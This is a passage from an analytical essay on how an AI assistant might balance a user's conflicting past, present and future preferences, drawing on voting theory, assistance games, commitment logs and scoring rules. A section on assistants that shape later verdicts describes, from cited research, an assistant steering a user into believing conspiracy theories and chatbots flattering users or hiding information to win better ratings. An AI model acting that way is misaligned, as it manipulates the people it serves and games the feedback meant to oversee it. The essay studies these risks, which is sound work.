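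In the simplest case, two members meet twice, and each cares about each decision with a strength from 0 to 1. Using a vote at the first meeting raises a member's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, whatever the other member does. Saving it raises their chance at the second meeting by the same amount. The average strength at the second meeting will be 0.5, so a member should use the vote at the first meeting only if they care more than that. They also have no reason to vote for the option they like less.

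Casella assumes the members have no present bias. If they had a β of 0.5, they would use their votes on anything with a strength above 0.25. They would vote too often at the first meeting but still do better over the two meetings than under ordinary voting, where everyone casts one vote each time. By Casella's formulas, counting both meetings equally, storable votes improve on ordinary voting by 12.5% without present bias and by about 9.4% with it. Present bias harms this system less than it harmed the yearly claim because no one can use a vote before receiving it.

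The advantage is less certain with more voters. If needs are evenly spread and there are only two meetings, storable votes do slightly worse than ordinary ones for committees of three or five. Members use all their remaining votes at the last meeting whether they care or not, so someone who saved a vote may defeat a majority over something trivial. A past, a present and a future self would make a committee of three. Casella finds that storable votes do better over longer periods, and when strong preferences are less common than mild ones.

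People seem able to handle such a system. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) found that participants didn't use the theoretically best strategies but cast more votes when they cared more, and the results were almost as good as the theory predicted. The participants were separate people, though, and nobody seems to have tried storable votes among one person's selves.

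### Taking turns

Budgets deal with how strongly people feel about each decision. Recent work on repeated voting, also called temporal voting, instead studies whether everyone gets their way often enough. In each round, voters mark the options they approve of and a voting rule picks one. A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which they approved of the winner.

Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024), in *Temporal Elections*, prove that choosing the most approved option in each round is strategy-proof. But if 51% of voters want the same thing every time, the other 49% may never get anything. A rule could instead make the least satisfied voter as satisfied as possible, but Elkind and colleagues prove that no rule that does this without using chance can be strategy-proof.

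Their proof works for three friends choosing two dinners. On the first night, all three want pizza, and on the second, each wants something different. If they are honest, they all enjoy the pizza, but only one of them enjoys the second dinner. One of the two who miss out could instead claim to want sushi on the first night. To give everybody at least one good meal, the group would then have to order pizza first and the liar's choice second, and the liar would enjoy both. The lie works by hiding a wish the group would have satisfied anyway. An assistant that tried to make up for past disappointments would give its user the same incentive to complain about evenings they had enjoyed.

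A weaker guarantee of honesty is easier to achieve. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, call a rule online strategy-proof if no voter can get a better result in the current round by lying in it. They prove that several known rules meet this standard. One of them, Perpetual Phragmén, also guarantees groups a fair share of the rounds. For example, if a third of the voters agree with each other in 30 rounds, at least one of them will approve of the winner in at least 10.

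If pizza is sure to win tonight, present bias removes the reason to lie under such a rule only when a person doesn't care at all about later dinners. Hiding their love of pizza won't change tonight's dinner, so even a slight interest in the next one is reason enough to do it. Borodin and Lueger show that Perpetual Phragmén rewards this lie. A person might still be honest if they weren't sure that pizza would win, because the lie could then lose them the dinner they want tonight.

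Borodin and Lueger know of no rule that is fully strategy-proof and also guarantees groups a fair share from the start. Taking turns comes close. Voters take turns in a fixed order, and in each round an option approved by the voter whose turn it is wins. Nobody can influence anyone else's turn, so there is never a reason to lie. The result can be unfair over a short period. If two of four voters always agree, they should get their way at least once in two rounds, but the first two turns might belong to the other two. As the number of rounds grows, each group's share approaches what fairness requires.

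These results don't carry over easily to one person's selves, because they assume that the same voters take part in every round. A voter who loses one round can expect to win a later one, but if Monday's Alice loses, a later Alice benefits from the next turn, and she may want something else. An assistant could avoid this problem by treating lasting sides of a person as the voters, such as the Alice who wants to be healthy and the Alice who enjoys fast food. It would then have to decide which side each order came from, and Alice could claim to be whichever side was due a turn.

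The assistant could instead assign turns by date, using records and forecasts on days that belong to Alice's past or future selves. Nothing Alice said could change whose day it was. But she could still choose when to ask. If Thursday belonged to a thrifty past self, she could wait until Friday to book her holiday.

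## Can the assistant rely on conduct, records and later verdicts instead of claims?

Caps and budgets limit the effect of a strong claim, but an assistant using them still learns about its user's wishes mainly from what the user says. It could also look at what the user does, keep a log of earlier decisions, or wait to see how the user's later selves judge the results. These are all harder to fake than a statement, though the present self can influence each of them.

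### Learning from what people do

Computer scientists model this kind of learning as an assistance game, in which a machine acts for a person and learns their preferences from their behaviour. With one person, both sides have the same goal, so the person does best by showing the machine what they want as clearly as possible. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people who want different things. Each person first does some of the work themselves, and the machine then uses what it observed to try to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities.

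We can treat one user's past and present selves as the people in this game. Suppose an assistant fills its user's social calendar. The records show that the past self went out two evenings a week, and the present self would like to go out four. The assistant uses a common learning method that in effect reproduces the average of the behaviour it has seen, so it arranges three evenings. If the present self wants four, it has to act as though it wanted more:

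demonstration = number of selves × result wanted − total of the other demonstrations

Here that is 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, so the present self should go out six evenings while the assistant is learning. This exaggerates the wish through conduct, and it works just as exaggerated reports did when the assistant averaged several of them.

Real behaviour has many features besides the number of evenings out, and there may be no demonstration that matches the target on all of them. The best lie is then the demonstration that comes closest. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the task gets bigger. Researchers had hoped that some systems would be safe because working out the best lie would take too long, but this system lacks that protection. The liar needs to know what the others demonstrated, which the present self can usually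 remember.

### When a false demonstration has a price

Going out six evenings a week is tiring for someone who wants to go out four. Fickinger and colleagues include this cost by supposing that each person chooses the demonstration with the highest value of

λ × (its direct value to the person) + (expected value of what the machine does afterwards)

The weight λ measures how much the person cares about the demonstration itself compared with the machine's later actions. If λ is zero, demonstrating is just another way of voting, and Gibbard's theorem about rules that use chance applies.

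In the simplest case, the person makes one choice and the machine then makes one. Suppose all utilities are whole numbers from 0 to M. A false demonstration means choosing something worth at least 1 less than one's favourite, so the person loses at least λ and gains at most M from the machine's choice. If λ is greater than M, lying never benefits the person, whatever rule the machine uses to combine the demonstrations. If utilities don't have to be whole numbers, the threshold is M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anybody's best option and a worse one. This doesn't contradict Gibbard, because people now care about their own demonstration as well as the final choice.

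Smaller values of λ still help. Suppose three selves each vote for one of three dinners, and the assistant breaks ties at random. The present self values the dinners at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two selves vote for its second and third choices. If the present self votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to it on average. If it votes for its second choice, that dinner wins and is worth 0.4, so it gains 0.07 by lying. But if λ is 1 and it also has to eat tonight the dinner it votes for, it loses 0.1 by lying, which is more than it gains. A self that valued the dinners at 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18 would lose only 0.02 and would still lie.

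Fickinger and colleagues prove that, if each voter's utilities add up to 1, a third of all possible sets of utilities give the voter a reason to lie in some situation when λ is 0, and a ninth do when λ is 1. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3 + 6λ) for any λ, which is about 4% when λ is 4 and never reaches zero.

λ is small when an assistant saves its user much work. If the user cooks for a month while the assistant learns, and the assistant then chooses 300 dinners, λ is only about 0.1. The share of utilities that reward lying is then 28%, only slightly less than the original third. An earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers longer demonstrations. Suppose a person's favourite is worth 1 to them and the next best option 0.9. By that paper's formula, honesty is sure to beat every strategy that shows the favourite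 less than 90% of the time only if the person makes more than 100 real choices for each one the machine makes, and few people would want an assistant that did so little.

An honest demonstration also reveals only a person's favourite, so the assistant can miss a good compromise, as happened with Sunday lunch under random dictatorship. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people choose repeatedly but granting each option only once. People who prefer to have good things sooner will then choose in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking.

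### What costly conduct reveals about absent selves

Present bias should make demonstrations more honest. The user eats the demonstrated dinner tonight, while the benefits of misleading the assistant come later, and the present self discounts them by a factor of β. If β is 0.5, a λ of 1 has the same effect as a λ of 2, and the share of utilities that give the user a reason to lie drops from a ninth to a fifteenth. But the demonstration is reliable evidence only of what the present self wants. If Alice buys and eats a burger on a Friday, the assistant can be confident that she wants burgers on Fridays, but it has learned very little about what she wants on Mondays.

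A sacrifice is good evidence that a person expects their later selves to gain, while an indulgence is only weak evidence that they expect those selves not to lose. The gym members described earlier had an average β of about 0.55. Someone with that β who gives up a pleasure worth 10 today for a later benefit must expect the benefit to be worth at least 18, since 10/0.55 is about 18. Someone who takes the pleasure shows only that they expect the later cost to be less than 18, which could still be well above 10. In both cases the assistant is learning the present self's guess about later selves, which may be wrong.

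Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an algorithm that makes similar inferences from the routes people take through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. One walker heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. If the first walker had wanted doughnuts all along, they would have gone to a branch closer to where they started. The algorithm infers that this walker probably preferred the café but didn't foresee the temptation, and that the second may have foreseen it. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain the same routes, the participants also favoured explanations about temptation.

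In another test, the walker ate doughnuts on two occasions out of three, yet the algorithm gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A model that ignored temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. But 59% is not much better than a coin toss, and the algorithm defines what a person prefers by their utilities before any discount for delay, which already favours the patient self. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that a discount rate estimated from behaviour may be an artefact of the method rather than something the person really values.

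Choices about commitment might be more revealing. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues that people who foresee temptation will pay to restrict their later choices, while people who discount the future because it is uncertain will prefer to stay flexible. The gym experiment casts doubt on this, because about half the members who committed to going more often also committed to going less. An assistant could offer both kinds of contract and draw conclusions only about people who accept one and refuse the other.

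### A log of commitments and overrides

Conduct from last year helps only if there is a record of it. In August 2026, the MIT researcher Schrage proposed in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?* that AI agents deliberately keep such records. Schrage begins with a finance chief who goes through seventeen recommendations from an AI agent after midnight and approves nearly all of them. Schrage worries that an agent may faithfully serve the wrong version of this person, because it sides with whichever self is giving the instructions.

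The user would first write a charter, which tells the agent what it may do alone, what it should question and when it must ask. The sample charter for a finance chief includes the line "You may not treat my latest instruction as automatically superior" to earlier commitments. The agent would also keep a ledger of what the user committed to, what the agent proposed and what actually happened. Suppose the charter says to flag any supplier's renewal that raises the price by more than 5%, and at 11 p.m. the finance chief tells the agent to push one through. The agent neither obeys nor refuses. It logs the conflict and shows it to the user to resolve. (If the offer expires at midnight, of course, waiting amounts to refusing.)

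For important decisions, Schrage adds a delay called Reflective Escrow. The agent finishes the work but withholds it until the user revises the request by changing an assumption, a measure of success, a constraint or a trade-off. Rewording doesn't count. A user in a hurry could still invent a changed assumption, such as a rumour that the supplier has other buyers. But a specific claim goes on record and is easier to check later than "this is urgent".

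Schrage admits to using the language of game theory "without doing game theory's math" and says that the formal modelling "comes later", so nobody has proved that any self would be honest under this system. Earlier results suggest where it would be vulnerable. If the finance chief knows that later selves usually get two percentage points more than the charter allows, they can write 3% to get 5%. The earlier self has then overstated their wishes in the charter, as Monday's Alice did by striking out the takeaway.

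### Who can write and erase the record?

Schrage accepts that none of a person's selves has a natural right to write the charter. Its authority is meant to come from how the user wrote it: after reflection, away from temptation, and with a willingness to be judged by the results. That would rule out a charter written in the middle of the night, but it wouldn't settle a conflict between two calm selves, such as Parfit's young socialist and the landowner he becomes.

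Like Beeminder's automatic data, a log that the agent keeps doesn't rely on the user's word. But the user can bypass it, as when a finance chief overrules the agent by phoning the supplier and the log doesn't record the override.

Deleting entries would be simpler still. If the present self deletes last year's messages, the assistant has no record of the past self's preferences to weigh, and the present self gains in the same way as when it persuades the assistant to ignore the future self.

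To stop users from misrepresenting their wishes by deleting records, an assistant could let them add dated corrections but not remove anything. However, people have ordinary reasons to delete old messages, and some would find an assistant that never forgot oppressive. As a compromise, the assistant could honour the deletion but fill the gap with a fixed ballot, as it could for an excluded future self. It could also delay deletions by a month, so that they came too late to affect the decision that prompted them. Schrage says that companies using such a system need explicit rules on who owns the data and who may audit or interpret it. Employees would write their own charters, and the employer could check only that a charter existed, that the employee had really agreed to it, and that departures from it were visible.

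### Scoring a promise not to object

Logs don't contain the wishes of a user's future selves, but the assistant can wait and see whether those selves object. It could then reward users for forecasting their objections accurately. A scoring rule bases a forecaster's reward on the forecast and the outcome. Statisticians call the rule proper if forecasters can always maximize their expected reward by reporting what they believe.

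Suppose that a traveller states the probability r that they will want to change the dates of a trip, and later pays

penalty = £100 × (r − x)²

where x is 1 if they ask for new dates and 0 if they don't. A traveller who privately thinks the chance is 60%, and says so, expects to pay 0.6 × £16 + 0.4 × £36, or £24. If they say that the dates are final, so that r is 0, they expect to pay 0.6 × £100, or £60. In general, misstating the probability by d adds £100 × d² to the expected penalty.

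This keeps a forecaster honest if they don't care what the assistant does with the forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies forecasters who have a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. An ordinary scoring rule may not keep that forecaster honest.

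The traveller has a similar interest. At the earlier prices (£100 for a fixed ticket, £150 for a flexible one and £100 for a replacement), the assistant buys the fixed ticket if the chance of a change is below 50%. The traveller can therefore get it by reporting a chance just under 50%, without claiming that the dates are final, and this adds only about £1 to the expected penalty.

Present bias makes the lie more attractive. At a 60% chance, the fixed ticket costs £100 now and £60 later on average. With a β of 0.55, the later £60 feels like £33, so the fixed ticket seems £17 cheaper than the flexible one. The penalty also comes later, so the extra £1 feels like 55p. To outweigh the £17, the assistant would have to replace the £100 in the formula with about £3,100. An honest traveller would then expect to pay about £740 in penalties. Setting the right amount would also require knowing β, and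 *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* (2019) notes that researchers haven't agreed on its size. And the penalty falls on the later self, who already has to pay for a new ticket.

Boutilier's solution is to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. For the traveller, the assistant could charge £150 for either ticket, put the £50 saved on a fixed one into a pool shared with other travellers, and pay for replacement tickets from the pool. The traveller's costs would then be the same whatever they reported, so even a small penalty for inaccuracy would make an honest report their best choice. If everyone reported honestly, the pool would at least break even on average, because the assistant would buy fixed tickets only for people with less than an even chance of changing their dates.

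This works for tickets because the assistant knows the prices. In general, the decision maker has to know how much the forecaster gains from each decision. Boutilier proves that if the decision maker knows each of the forecaster's utilities to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. For someone who wants a motorbike, that range could be very wide, and if the assistant asked how much they want it, they could overstate that too.

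### Forecasts that make themselves true

The later self also decides whether to object, so a penalty can deter the objection it was meant to reveal. If the traveller said that the dates were final, asking for new ones costs a £100 penalty. A later self who would pay up to £80 to travel on another day will keep quiet, and the false forecast will look accurate.

A forecast can also change the outcome without any threat. Suppose the chance of an objection is 20% plus half of the user's forecast, because people who have promised not to complain feel bound by their promise. A forecast of 40% would be accurate, since 20% plus half of 40% is 40%, and the expected penalty would be £24. A user who forecast 0% would still object 20% of the time, so the forecast would be inaccurate, but the expected penalty would be only £20.

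*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some situations. If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a different rule can bring the best report as close to the truth as one likes, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. An assistant would therefore do better to ask whether the user will object than which of several complaints they will make. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that gives experts no reason to manipulate the outcome, in a model that allows for audits.

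If the assistant asked other people instead, they might overestimate what the person will do. On Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events, many people open markets about themselves, such as whether they will go to the gym three times this week. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these markets with markets about outside events. People achieved the personal outcomes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, while the gap for outside events was only 0.9 points. Traders who had dealt with the person before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side.

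When the correction came, it was late and often from the person. Their orders accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for people who opened markets on outside events. Adjusting the prices with a formula learned from earlier markets improved the forecasts by only 1.5%. The user seems to have information that outsiders lack, so an assistant can't easily avoid asking the user.

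### Assistants that shape the verdict

If later verdicts are also used to judge how well the assistant has done, it has a reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues compare several ways of choosing whose judgment counts. In their example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterward.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What the assistant does |
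|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The self at the start judges every later step | Leaves Bob alone if he starts as he is now, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Real-time reward | Each self judges its own moment | Makes Bob a believer if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The last self judges everything in hindsight | Makes Bob a believer even if it plans only one step ahead |

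Under real-time reward, the first theory loses 100 points, the second regains them, and each one after that adds more. Final reward removes the initial loss, because by the end Bob has become a believer and approves of the first theory too. Carroll and colleagues call this a "carte blanche" for influence. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people rate a response after reading it. A chatbot can then get a better rating by flattering them or hiding information.

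Initial reward ignores what later selves want, which can be just as bad. If Bob starts as a believer and later drifts away, the assistant has to draw him back. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, although poetry wouldn't make him happy. The assistant persuades him to become one and keeps him at it even after he comes to hate it.

Changing when the user gives the verdict doesn't solve the problem. Asking years later gives the assistant more time to change the user's mind, but asking immediately can reward clickbait, which people enjoy briefly and soon regret. Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing only actions that every self the person might become would rate at least as highly as having no assistant. In Bob's case, only inaction meets that standard. Kanwal and Tran conclude that such caution makes alignment trivial unless one also decides which changes of preference are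 acceptable.

Scoring the user's forecasts would add to the danger. If the user's present self had promised not to object later, and later selves were going to judge the assistant, both the present self and the assistant would benefit if the assistant persuaded the later self to be content. The record would then show an accurate forecast and a satisfied user.

### Change, noise or lie?

Even without such influence, a later verdict that contradicts an earlier report is poor evidence of lying. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of children, the years on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients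 and features shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were less consistent when the choice was harder. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less.

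The participants had no evident reason to lie, since no real patient's treatment depended on their answers, so their answers give a rough idea of how often honest people contradict themselves. Suppose that one report in twenty to an assistant is a lie, that every lie later conflicts with the user's other answers, and that 6% to 20% of honest reports do too. Then only 21% to 47% of the contradictions come from lies, and an assistant that treated every contradiction as a lie would be wrong more than half the time.

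Real changes in preference are also hard to separate from noise. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an assistant should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should probably prefer the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. But a present self with something to gain could misreport those reasons too.

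Consistency doesn't prove honesty either, since someone who always says that Friday is essential will look more reliable than someone who honestly wavers. The direction of a person's errors might reveal overstating, because tired or undecided people should err both ways, while people who overstate err towards what they want. An assistant could check for this across many reports by comparing how strongly a user states a preference when the answer affects a decision with how they answer similar questions when nothing depends on them. That could show that the user tends to exaggerate, but not whether they were exaggerating today. If the assistant then discounted their claims, they would have a reason to exaggerate more.

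## Should an assistant guard against the person it is talking to?

An assistant that discounts its user's claims treats the user as a possible opponent. There are four main objections to this: there may be nobody to cheat, since only one person is involved; the user may be sincere; the user may be right; and suspicion itself does harm.

### Is there anybody to cheat?

Some smokers carry no cigarettes, so that they have to beg for each one. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) writes that such people behave like two people in "a continual contest for control".

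Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes this contest from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who expects to want a late film tonight usually asks for a hotel room with a television, so that they can act on that wish later. Someone who is trying not to watch the film asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra, to frustrate the same wish. People can manage ordinary changes of mood much as a parent divides treats among children. In the contest, Schelling sees no manager, only selves who take turns in command and play a strategic game against each other. They can hardly bargain, because they are never present at the same time.

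Schelling claims only that people act *as if* they were several selves. Many philosophers would resist the stronger claim that they really are. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that a person is one agent for a practical reason. If the two halves of someone's brain sent contradictory orders to their limbs, neither half would achieve anything, so they have to agree. The same need extends over time, because careers and friendships take years and even the smallest action extends into the future. She concludes that the idea of a self that exists only in the present has no clear content. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, similarly holds that almost everything we do intentionally belongs to some longer plan.

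If she is right, Aneri deceived only a piece of software when she gave police work a false 1. She was only correcting for a weight on her future wishes that she had not chosen, which looks more like self-defence than manipulation.

But the arithmetic of misreporting doesn't depend on the number of people. It requires only conflicting wishes and a rule that weighs them. A comparison from Korsgaard also helps show when a false report is a wrong. She says that a nation becomes a state when its citizens adopt a way of settling their conflicts and treat its decisions as authoritative. If Aneri adopted the assistant's rule as her own way of settling conflicts, she undermines it by giving it false numbers. If a developer imposed the rule on her, she has broken no agreement, and the objection is much stronger.

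An assistant can't wait for philosophers to settle what makes someone the same person over time. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, compare theories based on psychology, the body, the stories people tell about their lives, and social ties. They find serious problems with each and conclude that a unified self is as hard to defend as multiple selves. Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, takes a middle position, on which several personas can conflict within a single underlying mind, as Alice's do about dinner.

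### What if the user means it?

Schelling compares a person's preferences to a map. A drowsy person sees it in poor light, while an overexcited one sees some parts too brightly lit. Anger or infatuation can raise one value above all the others for a while. People in that state propose marriage, place large bets or tear up their wills, and they aren't lying about what they want. Schelling also says that someone terrified of dying may misrepresent the choice even to themselves, as people who dread the dentist may misdescribe their symptoms. He offers these as familiar examples and doesn't measure how common they are.

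A sincere report of a passing passion can move the assistant's decision as far as a misreport can. Suppose someone comes home from a wonderful weekend away and honestly wants to spend their whole bonus on travel, though a week later they would want to spend only 0.6 of it. In the earlier bonus example, their report raises the mean as much as the false claim did and leaves the median unchanged.

The median rule and random dictatorship are both strategy-proof, so they remove the motive to lie, but an honest enthusiast has no such motive. The median still protects this user because it limits how far one extreme ballot can move the result, whatever made the ballot extreme. Random dictatorship gives no such protection, because the assistant spends everything if it happens to draw the present self. A savings floor or a fixed trigger, such as a hold on large payments at night, also works on sincere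 users because it applies whatever their motive.

Other remedies depend on the user privately knowing that their report is wrong. A penalty for inaccurate forecasts won't change the answer of a traveller who is certain that the dates are final, because they expect no penalty. Making someone do a chore for a takeaway separates weak cravings from strong ones, but someone in the middle of a strong craving will gladly do the chore. An assistant can look for exaggeration by asking similar questions when nothing depends on the answers, but an elated user will sound just as keen.

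Delay is an unusual safeguard because it can work better on sincere people than on liars. Schelling notes that the law often uses waiting periods to stop an impetuous self, which may not stay in control long enough to outlast them. Strong feelings fade during the wait, but someone who lies for a settled reason, such as Aneri's lasting preference for conservation work, can wait a week and tell the same lie again.

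An assistant can choose a cap or a delay without deciding whether its user is honest. It also doesn't need to accuse anyone, which matters if most strong claims are sincere.

### What if the present self is right?

In a film of *Moby Dick* that Schelling saw as a boy, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought this was an easy case, because he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he noticed that he was judging it as someone who wasn't about to be burned. He decided that he couldn't weigh an hour of extreme pain against the rest of a life, and that he was "taking sides" by supporting the Ahab who wanted to live.

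Schelling found a bias in his own view of people who won't get up in the morning. He wrote only when he was awake, so nobody spoke for the self that might prefer to stay in bed. Developers also write an assistant's rules while awake and calm, and may sympathise too easily with the self who makes plans. That self isn't always sensible. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) describes a boy who takes a blanket off his bed while he is warm, then curses his earlier self when he is cold in the night.

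Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote two writers on decision-making who share this doubt. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that what people do on impulse may be among the best experiences of their lives, even if they would have chosen differently beforehand and regret it later. He asks why the earlier or later self should have authority over the self acting in the moment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people judged painful experiences differently while they were happening than afterwards, asks which self should decide what a future self will go through.

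Mitrouchev and Buonomo consider several answers and find all of them arbitrary:

- If the present self decides, nothing explains why being present matters so much.
- If the first self decides, it needs a contract with selves who do not yet exist.
- A majority of selves might consist mostly of the impulsive ones, and the selves need not deserve equal votes.
- If the selves from a person's most mature years decide, someone has to say which years those are, and people can be inconsistent in those years too.

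A person's later self may also side with their present one. Keinan and Kivetz report in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people's regret at having resisted temptation grows over time. An assistant might predict that Alice, at seventy, would regret the dinners she had skipped. That regret wouldn't prove that she should have eaten them, because by then she would already have had any health benefit from skipping them.

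Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, asks when a government may nudge people towards choices that will change their values. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment, but a nudge may change the values they judge by. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a childless person values a life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8. If they adopt, they will value parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 4, so they would approve of the nudge afterwards whether or not it had been legitimate.

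Asking whether they prefer parenthood both before and after isn't enough either. Suppose they now value parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 120, but adopting would lower these figures to 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, yet adopting would leave them with a life they value very little. Pettigrew's solution is to ask at both times but to use a weighted average of the selves' utilities. With a weight of 3/4 on the present self, his sums before the decision are:

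| Example | Parenthood | Childless life |
|---|---|---|
| Parenthood becomes a joy | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Parenthood becomes a disappointment | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 | 120 |

The nudge towards adoption can be acceptable in the first case but not in the second. Pettigrew lets people choose, within limits, how much weight to give each of their selves. They usually owe every self some weight, and may owe more to the selves the decision will affect most.

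This helps Aneri. With a weight of 3/4 on her present self, police work scores 4.75 and conservation scores 5, so she gets the conservation job by telling the truth. She needed to lie only because her assistant used a weight of 0.6. Pettigrew also thinks that a government should almost always respect a person's own view of what is rational, even if that person still heavily discounts the future after hearing the arguments against doing so. If someone hasn't decided how much their future selves should count, he would allow a nudge only with strong evidence of what they would have decided. Otherwise a powerful body would be shaping people's goals for them, and a company whose assistant ran millions of people's lives could be one.

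The present self's authority is therefore a good reason to let users set the weights, but not to let them change the weights during each decision, since Aneri could then set hers to 1 whenever she disliked the result. An assistant could ask for the weights before the user knows which choices they will affect, and let the user revise them for later choices. For decisions that would still be hard, Sunstein (2024) suggests we may have to ask directly what makes people's lives go well, or see what informed people tend to choose.

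### An emergency at one in the morning

Even a justified rule can do harm in a real emergency. Suppose Maya once told her assistant to wait until morning before making any payment above £500 that she requests between midnight and 6 a.m. At 1 a.m. she asks for a £700 ticket for a noon flight to Lisbon. She says it can't wait because her brother is in hospital there.

This may be true, or her friends may be at a festival in Lisbon and she may have learned that mentioning illness gets results. The message, the hour and her past behaviour would be the same in either case, as would her answers to any follow-up questions. The assistant could demand a letter from the hospital, but that might take until morning and would be cruel if she were telling the truth.

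Suppose that if the assistant waits until 6 a.m., there is a 50% chance that the flight will have sold out. Missing it in a real emergency would be as bad for Maya as losing £10,000. If there is no emergency, she will have lost interest by morning, and an ordinary ticket will have wasted £700. A refundable ticket costs £60 more, which she can't get back. Let q be the probability that the emergency is real. The expected losses are:

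holding the payment = £5,000 × q

buying an ordinary ticket = £700 × (1 − q)

buying a refundable ticket = £60

Holding the payment is better than buying an ordinary ticket only if q is below about 12%. The refundable ticket is better than both if q is between about 1% and 91%, so the assistant can be very unsure whether Maya is honest and still know what to do. If she lied and still wants to go in the morning, she will keep the ticket, but the hold would have ended by then anyway.

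Buying any ticket goes against her literal instruction, so it would be better if she had agreed to this exception when she set up the hold. Schelling foresaw the same problem for people who had asked the authorities to take away their driving licences. They might one day urgently need to drive, and any way of releasing them would have to be hard to abuse. A refundable purchase is fairly hard to abuse, because she would gain so little by making a false claim.

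### Other costs of suspicion

The idea of separate selves can justify a great deal of interference. Rasmusen (2012) points out that if we count a person's selves separately when measuring welfare, suppressing a vice can be desirable even for someone without present bias. This treats harm to the future self like pollution that harms a neighbour. Rasmusen's conclusion depends on conditions, including whether the future self could compensate the present one. An assistant that adopted this reasoning could interfere with a user who had considered the future carefully and cared less about it than about the present.

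Suspicion also encourages surveillance, because each attempt to make lying harder gives the assistant a reason to collect more information about the person. Schelling imagined smokers granting the state a perpetual search warrant, or letting anyone on a chosen list report them. An assistant with access to someone's messages and bank account could check their claims without a warrant.

Other people might then want the record. Schelling was most troubled by the objection that employers, judges or spouses might pressure people into binding themselves "voluntarily". He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. A landlord could similarly ask a tenant to let an assistant lock away part of their wages, or to show how often they had broken their own spending rules.

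These drawbacks are a reason to prefer safeguards that need little information. A refundable ticket requires no judgment of Maya's character, whereas giving her claims less weight requires a record of her past claims and hurts her most when she is telling the truth.

### Obey, ask, delay, record or refuse

The best response depends on how much is at stake, whether the user can undo the choice, and how soon they have to make it.

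| Policy | Where it works best | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Small choices, and larger ones that are easy to undo | None |
| Record the conflict | Choices that recur, such as weekly spending | Some privacy |
| Ask | Large choices, if there is time to talk | A few minutes, and perhaps some distress |
| Delay | Large choices that are hard to undo and have no deadline | The wait |
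| Refuse | Large choices that are hard to undo, if the user arranged the refusal in advance | Possibly everything at stake |

Alice's takeaway falls in the first row. She can choose a different meal tomorrow, and an assistant that argued about every burger would soon become unbearable. But if she wants to sell her house the day after a pipe bursts, a delay of a few weeks does little harm and may keep her from making a decision she can't reverse. Recording conflicts may help her see a pattern across many orders, while leaving today's decision unchanged.

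Refusal is milder if the user can easily act without the assistant. Alice can still order a burger herself, so an assistant that won't order one for her is like a friend who won't hand over a cigarette. If the assistant controls her only bank account, its refusal is closer to what the sailors did to Ahab.

The hardest cases are large, irreversible choices with a deadline, such as whether to accept an offer on a house before it expires at midnight. The assistant could show the user their earlier wishes, ask one or two questions and then obey. Under this policy, it will sometimes follow the instructions of a liar or an infatuated buyer. But the user often knows things that the assistant doesn't, and will have to live with the result either way.

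### Reasoning with the user

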